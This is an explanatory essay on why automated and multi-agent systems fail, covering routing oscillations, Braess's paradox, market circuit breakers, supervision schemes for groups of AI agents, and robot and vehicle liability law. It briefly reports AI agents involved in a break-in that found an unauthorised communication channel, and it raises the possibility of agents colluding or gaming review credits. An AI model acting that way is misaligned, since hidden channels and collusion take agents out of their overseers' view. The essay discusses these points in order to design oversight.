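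In the three-network oscillation, each network had a direct route to the destination, but network 1 preferred to go through 3, 3 through 2, and 2 through 1. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks, 3 is also a customer of 1 and 2, and 1 is a customer of 2. Networks 1 and 2 follow the rules because they are choosing between routes through customers. Network 3 breaks the rules by preferring a route through its provider, network 2, to the direct route to its customer.

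If network 3 follows the rules, it always goes direct. Network 1 can then always go through 3. Network 2 can no longer go through 1, so it goes direct, and nothing changes again. The three networks could not all keep their old preferences under different relationships either, because each would have to be a provider of the next around the circle, which the third rule forbids.

Networks also have a financial reason to comply, since they don't have to pay a customer to carry traffic. Gao and Rexford suggest that this may be why such oscillations had not occurred on the real internet. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

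Checking for circles of providers is quick and keeps preferences private, unlike checking every network's preferences. The guarantee still holds when links or whole networks fail. But it depends on every network complying, and in the example one network that didn't comply kept all three switching. It also doesn't cover how fast the chosen routes are.

### A free road that costs everybody 15 minutes

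Even when everyone's choices settle, the result may be poor. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described an example in 1968. In the version in Futility Closet's *Braess’ Paradox* (2016), 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The narrow roads from Start to A and from B to End each take as many minutes as the number of cars on them divided by 100. The other two roads each always take 45 minutes. Half the drivers choose each route, so everybody takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

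Planners then add a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so every driver now takes both narrow roads and avoids the 45-minute roads. Each trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that no driver has a reason to switch back, since either old route would take 85 minutes.

If somebody could assign the routes, 500 drivers would use the link and 1,750 would take each of the old routes. Each narrow road would carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. The 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, an average of 64.7. This is the lowest possible average, but the arrangement won't last if drivers choose for themselves, because those who need 67.5 minutes would switch to the link.

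Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if every road's travel time rises linearly with traffic, selfish drivers' average travel time is at most 4/3 of the best possible average. In Braess's network that limit is 86.3 minutes, so a planner could rule out an average of 90 without predicting any driver's route. The actual average is 80 minutes, or 1.24 times the best.

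The straight-line assumption matters a lot. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and the other takes *x*¹⁰⁰ hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. Everybody takes the second road because it is never slower, so everybody spends an hour. If 5 percent took the first road instead, the average would fall to about 3.3 minutes, so selfish driving takes about 18 times as long as it needs to. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos prove only that selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would on the best possible routes.

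The bound also assumes that each driver is a tiny part of the traffic and that everyone has settled on a route. If each driver is a noticeable part of the traffic, the limit rises from 4/3 to 2.5 for roads where delay increases in a straight line with traffic. Neither limit applies while drivers keep switching routes. When all ten parking robots crowded into one aisle, each trip took 60 seconds, 1.5 times the best average of 40.

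Planners can also improve the outcome itself. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) note in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox occurs only when users choose independently, so a company that ran all 4,000 cars could avoid it by assigning the routes. A city could instead make the best arrangement stable by charging a toll worth 22.5 minutes of travel time on each narrow road. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that even adding delays to some roads can lower the 4/3 limit.

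### Limits from outside

Stock exchanges cannot choose traders' programs or expect them to cooperate, so they limit what those programs can do together. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares, and from 2013 they replaced these with price bands. For most of the day, shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

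A share that has averaged $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42, which rules out sales at one cent or $100,000. The band moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall more than how far. If a share fell another 5 percent before each of five pauses, it would end up 23 percent lower, but people would have had 25 minutes to find out why.

Limits can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit that limit twice in the first week, and regulators suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the rule stopped trading.

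Rate limits and spending caps apply the same idea to software. If a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents and the payment system lets each spend $50 a day, together they can't spend more than $50,000 a day, however they interact. A rate limit can also prevent a collapse like the one at AWS. In the earlier example with 12,000 servers, a manager that accepted 1,000 requests a minute and immediately refused the rest would never process expired ones, so it would finish in 12 minutes.

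Such caps are crude. The online shop's manager might reach its spending cap on the day of the holiday sale, when the shop most needs more capacity. A cap also limits only what it measures, so a spending cap won't stop an agent from sending a damaging email that costs almost nothing to send.

### What language-model agents change

Language-model agents weaken some assumption behind each of these guarantees.

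| Guarantee | What it assumes | What can go wrong with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity | Nobody can create energy from nothing. | One message can prompt many others at almost no cost. |
| Gao and Rexford's rules | Every network complies. | An agent may misread or ignore a rule. |
| The 4/3 bound | Many small users each choose the fastest route. | Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, or agents may coordinate. |
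| Spending caps | The payment system can tell who is spending. | An agent can run as several copies or under a new name. |

If each message between agents prompts 1.2 more on average, a single message leads to about 9,100 in the fiftieth round. Software outside the agents could restore something like passivity by giving each task a budget of 100 messages, which the agents must divide among themselves when they pass work on. Similarly, placing a spending cap on the owner's account, instead of on each agent, keeps the total limit from growing when agents are copied.

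Agents may also find connections that their operators didn't know about. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had discovered an unauthorised channel. A proof that treated the agents as separate would have been wrong once they found it. Official channels solve only part of the problem because, as Sifakis points out, the industry's new protocols let agents communicate but don't ensure that their interactions are reliable.

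### Proposals for supervising groups

Belter and Głąbowski propose a monitoring layer for the controllers in phone networks. It would record the assumptions behind each decision and check whether later changes invalidate them. For example, one controller might switch off a transmitter at night because a neighbouring transmitter covers the same streets. If another controller then tried to reduce the neighbouring transmitter's power, the layer would detect that the first decision depended on it and resolve the conflict before customers lost their signal. This is a sensible extension of runtime assurance, because it checks the combination of decisions as well as each one. But it works only for dependencies that somebody has recorded. So far it consists of an initial design and a formal model, and Belter and Głąbowski list experimental evaluation among the open challenges.

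Alqithami's accountability software has at least been tested extensively in simulation, with 87,480 runs. It keeps a tamper-evident record of interactions to trace harmful patterns. When some agents were hostile, it typically took 71 steps to detect a violation. With a tenth of the agents hostile, its main suspect was the right one 97 percent of the time.

Finding the culprits was easier than stopping the harm. The software's median improvement would cut a 10 percent violation rate only to 8.8 percent. The accompanying theorem is weaker still. It guarantees only that, under certain conditions, the long-run share of bad interactions stays below 100 percent, so a group in which 99 percent of interactions broke the rules would satisfy it. The designers also have to list the rules in advance. The simulated agents were learning programs simpler than language models.

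Törnberg looks to human institutions instead, and derives seven principles from research on how communities share resources and how scientists correct one another. His main example is a scientific journal run by and for agents. An operator would have to earn credits by reviewing other work before submitting its own. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. These review rules address the problem that copies of one model can make the same mistake, which makes agreement between ten copies weak evidence that they are right.

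Törnberg has built such a journal, MoltJournal, but reports no results from it. He acknowledges that agents might collude or write superficial reviews to earn credits. He proposes testing the rules by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different institutions. This is easier with agents than with people, because researchers can keep the models and resources the same while changing one rule. He also wants an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent, since penalising an agent achieves little if its owner can replace it with a fresh copy.

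## Who must keep the promise: law, standards and responsibility

Fink and Frincke point out that "Computer programs don't go to jail." A guarantee is therefore worth little unless a person or company is held responsible when it fails.

Lawmakers can require an outcome, such as a robot never leaving its garage. They can require a process, such as a written risk assessment. Or they can require a machine to do at least as well as a person would. Three sets of rules combine these requirements in different ways.

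| Rules | Main requirement | Situations nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A process for finding and reducing risks, plus some fixed outcomes | Mostly outside the manufacturer's duties, if nobody could have foreseen them |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A comparison with careful and competent drivers | Covered in principle, because we can ask what such a driver would have done |
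| United Nations Regulation No. 157 | An outcome (no foreseeable, preventable collisions), plus an audit of the manufacturer | Outside the collision rule |

### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers factory vehicles and robot arms, normally covers robotic lawnmowers, and probably covers our parking robot. It excludes cars approved for the road, so robotaxis need other rules.

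Some of its requirements are for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which operate with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer has to design their control systems so that:

- the machine does not act outside "its defined task and movement space";
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe;
- the system can record data about the safety decisions its software makes, and these records last for one year.

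All machinery under the regulation must also have a log of safety software versions and of interventions in the system. The log must cover the five years after each upload.

The first requirement, that the parking robot stay in the garage, is a safety property. The robot violates it by following a customer into the street, whatever the reason. A fence or a simple monitor can enforce this limit without anyone having to predict why the robot might leave. But most of the ways the robot could hurt somebody are inside the garage, where the limit doesn't help.

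Another rule forbids changes to a machine's settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. This would rule out the lesson our robot drew from forty coats, that shapes on back seats don't matter. But to comply, the manufacturer has to work out in advance which lessons are dangerous.

Manufacturers keep the records only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. This rule gives an injured customer no right to see them, although a court might order their release under other laws.

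It is also unclear which machines count as self-evolving, because the term is not among the 36 defined in the regulation's main list. A robot that keeps learning in the garage clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer could argue that a neural network trained once and then frozen does not.

### What the manufacturer has to foresee

The regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions don't intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A teenager riding on the back of the parking robot is an example. The manufacturer has to remove the hazard if possible, then add protection against any remaining risk, and only then warn people about whatever risk is still left. Control systems also have to withstand foreseeable attacks, such as a thief sending a false "wait" signal.

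Most of the detailed safety duties apply only under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations". A situation can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it, so a company can't escape these duties just by failing to anticipate a problem. The duties don't cover unforeseeable situations.

The regulation comes closest to covering the unforeseen in its rule for mobile machines that work without constant human control. If such a machine needs a remote supervisor, it must alert that person to "unforeseen or dangerous situations". Like the rule to slow down when uncertain, this fails if the machine doesn't recognise the problem. Cruise's software raised no such alarm when it misclassified a collision. The regulation also takes account of one of Bainbridge's points by directing manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration.

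The rules only partly cover interactions between machines. A manufacturer has to assess the risks when machines work together as an integral whole, such as a fleet of parking robots under one controller. The harder case, in which two robots from different makers happen to meet in an aisle, doesn't clearly fit that description.

Animals get partial coverage too. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both. Domestic animals include farm animals, so the cows at Harel and colleagues' livestock show would qualify, as would a cat asleep in the garage. A hedgehog in the path of an autonomous mower would not qualify unless hitting it also endangered a person, a domestic animal or the mower's safe operation. KitKat was a domestic animal, but this rule would not have covered the car that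 killed him, even in Europe.

### Rules for AI that arrive later

Manufacturers have complained about the regulation's newer parts. An industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warned that people might interpret them differently. The definition of "self-evolving" suggests this worry is reasonable. But according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the start date had not moved by August 2026, and harmonised standards for AI in machinery were not yet available. Such standards turn broad duties into numbers an engineer can test against, as the force limits for robots do.

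In July 2026 the EU also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act. The amended text, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, the most useful duties in situations nobody listed in advance.

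Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but has no record to show what went wrong. The concern about records is fair, given who can see them. The complaint about the delay is weaker, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products were not due to apply until the same date in 2028. Moving the rules therefore didn't create the gap, although the Commission could still write weaker rules.

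### Careful and competent drivers

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must decide whether a self-driving vehicle can travel safely and legally before authorising it, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the two aims of those principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them.

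A self-driving fleet can meet one of the two aims and miss the other. Suppose drivers overall have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and careful, competent drivers have 5. A fleet with 7 would make the roads safer by replacing ordinary drivers, but it would miss the first aim. A fleet with 4 would meet the first aim, but if cheap rides led people to travel 300 million miles instead of 100 million, there would be 12 serious crashes instead of 10. Whether that misses the second aim depends on whether "safer" means fewer crashes per mile or fewer in total.

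The first aim is also hard to measure. Crash statistics usually cover all drivers, including drunk ones, and nobody publishes a separate rate for careful and competent drivers. In 2025 the UK Government asked for evidence on how to measure safety performance, according to *Automated Vehicles*, its consultation on the draft principles. That consultation was under way in June 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

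Comparing a robotaxi with a careful human driver is especially useful in situations nobody listed, such as a person trapped under the car or a woman crouching beside its wheel to coax out a cat. In both cases, a careful driver would probably have checked before driving on. The comparison is less helpful for fleets, because thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, which has no equivalent in a single human driver.

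As well as testing before authorisation, the British system includes monitoring of vehicles in use, powers to enforce compliance and independent investigations. Companies must disclose safety data or face criminal penalties, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety*.

### The United Nations rules

Many countries approve cars under rules written by a United Nations forum. One of these rules, Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

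Guidance attached to the regulation uses a model driver to show which collisions are preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 times gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead, the model driver stops in time, so the automated car should too. If the lorry is 30 metres ahead, the model driver hits it.

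This is also a comparison with a careful person, but a much narrower one than Britain's. The model driver can only notice and brake. Engineers can calculate the result exactly, but they can't use that result to work out what a car should do when a person is trapped underneath it.

The forum had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would also cover city streets. The draft puts more weight on process. A manufacturer would have to run a safety management system, report on its vehicles once they are in service, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case can address more situations than a fixed set of tests, but the company seeking approval writes it.

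### Who is bound by a contract between two programs

None of these rules determines who pays for a bad deal. Fink and Frincke's automated manager, which used data from only the past seven days, bought an online shop enough internet capacity for 1,000 visitors an hour, but 3,000 arrived for the holiday sale. If the internet provider also uses a program to sell capacity, perhaps no person on either side has read the agreement.

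When two companies' programs make a contract with each other, the companies are bound by it. Programs generally can't be parties to a contract, so they act for whoever deployed them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The provider therefore owes the shop capacity for 1,000 visitors an hour and has supplied it. If 2 percent of visitors buy something and each sale earns $30, turning away 2,000 people costs the shop $1,200 an hour. The shop bears that loss unless its software supplier promised something better, and software licences usually limit such claims.

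The policy then causes the opposite mistake. The sale stays in the seven-day record, so the manager keeps buying capacity for 3,000 visitors an hour for up to a week after the crowd has gone, and the shop has to pay for that too.

In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left very few offers on its market. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual price, because its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided that Quoine had no right to do so. Because the programs couldn't know anything, the majority looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, and found that he had not expected to exploit anyone's mistake. One of the five judges disagreed, reasoning that any honest trader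 who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

The majority's approach makes contracts more reliable, but the dissent deals better with outcomes nobody intended. What a programmer was thinking months earlier has little bearing on whether it is fair to keep the proceeds of an obvious malfunction.

Fink and Frincke compare the capacity manager with eBay's auction software. A bidder sets a maximum price, the software bids up to it, and the bidder must pay if they win. This works because the bidder has chosen one product and knows the most it could cost. The shop could similarly cap its manager's spending, but a cap would not help when the manager buys too little.

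They also propose giving programs their own digital identities, separate from those of their supervisors. If a program exceeded its authority, its own signature would be on the agreement, which would help investigators but wouldn't necessarily release the shop from the agreement. A provider that had no way of knowing about a $5,000 limit could argue that it reasonably relied on the program, much as it might rely on a purchasing manager. The shop would be safer if it told the provider about the limit in advance.

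### Blame and cost

The holiday rush was unforeseen but easy to foresee, so it is fair to blame whoever wrote the policy. Unforeseeable outcomes are harder. The argument against blaming anyone for these is simple:

1. Blame is fair only if somebody should have acted differently.
2. Nobody can be expected to guard against a danger that nobody could have known about.
3. So nobody deserves blame for a truly unforeseeable outcome.

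Courts have sometimes left the victim with the cost. For years a tannery near Cambridge spilled small amounts of solvent, which seeped through the ground to a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. In December 1993 Britain's highest court decided that the tannery did not have to pay, because nobody there could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened.

The argument about blame is sound, but companies might want it to cover more cases than it does. Even when a kind of accident is foreseeable, its details often are not. Anybody could have predicted that a person would someday end up under a car, though not the exact sequence that left a woman under a Cruise robotaxi. Companies can also deserve blame for what they do after an accident. Cruise paid penalties in the United States for omitting from its reports that the car had dragged the woman.

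The argument also doesn't settle who should pay. If the company doesn't pay for an injury, the injured person usually will. The company chose to deploy the machine and earns money from it, while a pedestrian did neither. A $5 million bill would ruin most families, but the company can spread it across all its trips. If a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis makes 20 trips per car per day and has one unforeseeable accident of that size a year, the cost is about 7 cents a trip.

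It is therefore reasonable to make the company pay even when it doesn't deserve blame. Britain already does something similar. Under a 2018 law, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* notes that the 2024 Act also protects drivers from responsibility while the car is driving itself. That is fair because people perform poorly when they have to take over at the last second, as Bainbridge's work shows.

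The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software. A victim has to prove that a product was defective, but not that anybody was careless. A manufacturer can still generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which leaves the victim to bear the cost of truly unforeseeable harm.

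One objection to making companies pay is that it could discourage machines that are safer than people. A human driver normally pays only for accidents caused by carelessness, so a robotaxi company that must also pay for blameless ones is at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could remove that disadvantage by applying the same rule to both. New Zealand, for example, has compensated injured people through a public scheme since 1974, regardless of who was at fault. But a scheme like this gives companies less reason to prevent accidents unless those with worse records pay more into it.

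Emergent outcomes raise a more difficult objection, because several companies may have deployed the machines. If two makers' robots block an aisle and delay an ambulance, each maker can show that its own robot works perfectly in an empty aisle. Under one definition of emergence, nobody can divide such a result among the parts. A court can still divide the damages, for instance equally or by the number of robots each company runs. Equal shares would be crude, but they would give both makers a reason to agree on whose robot goes first.
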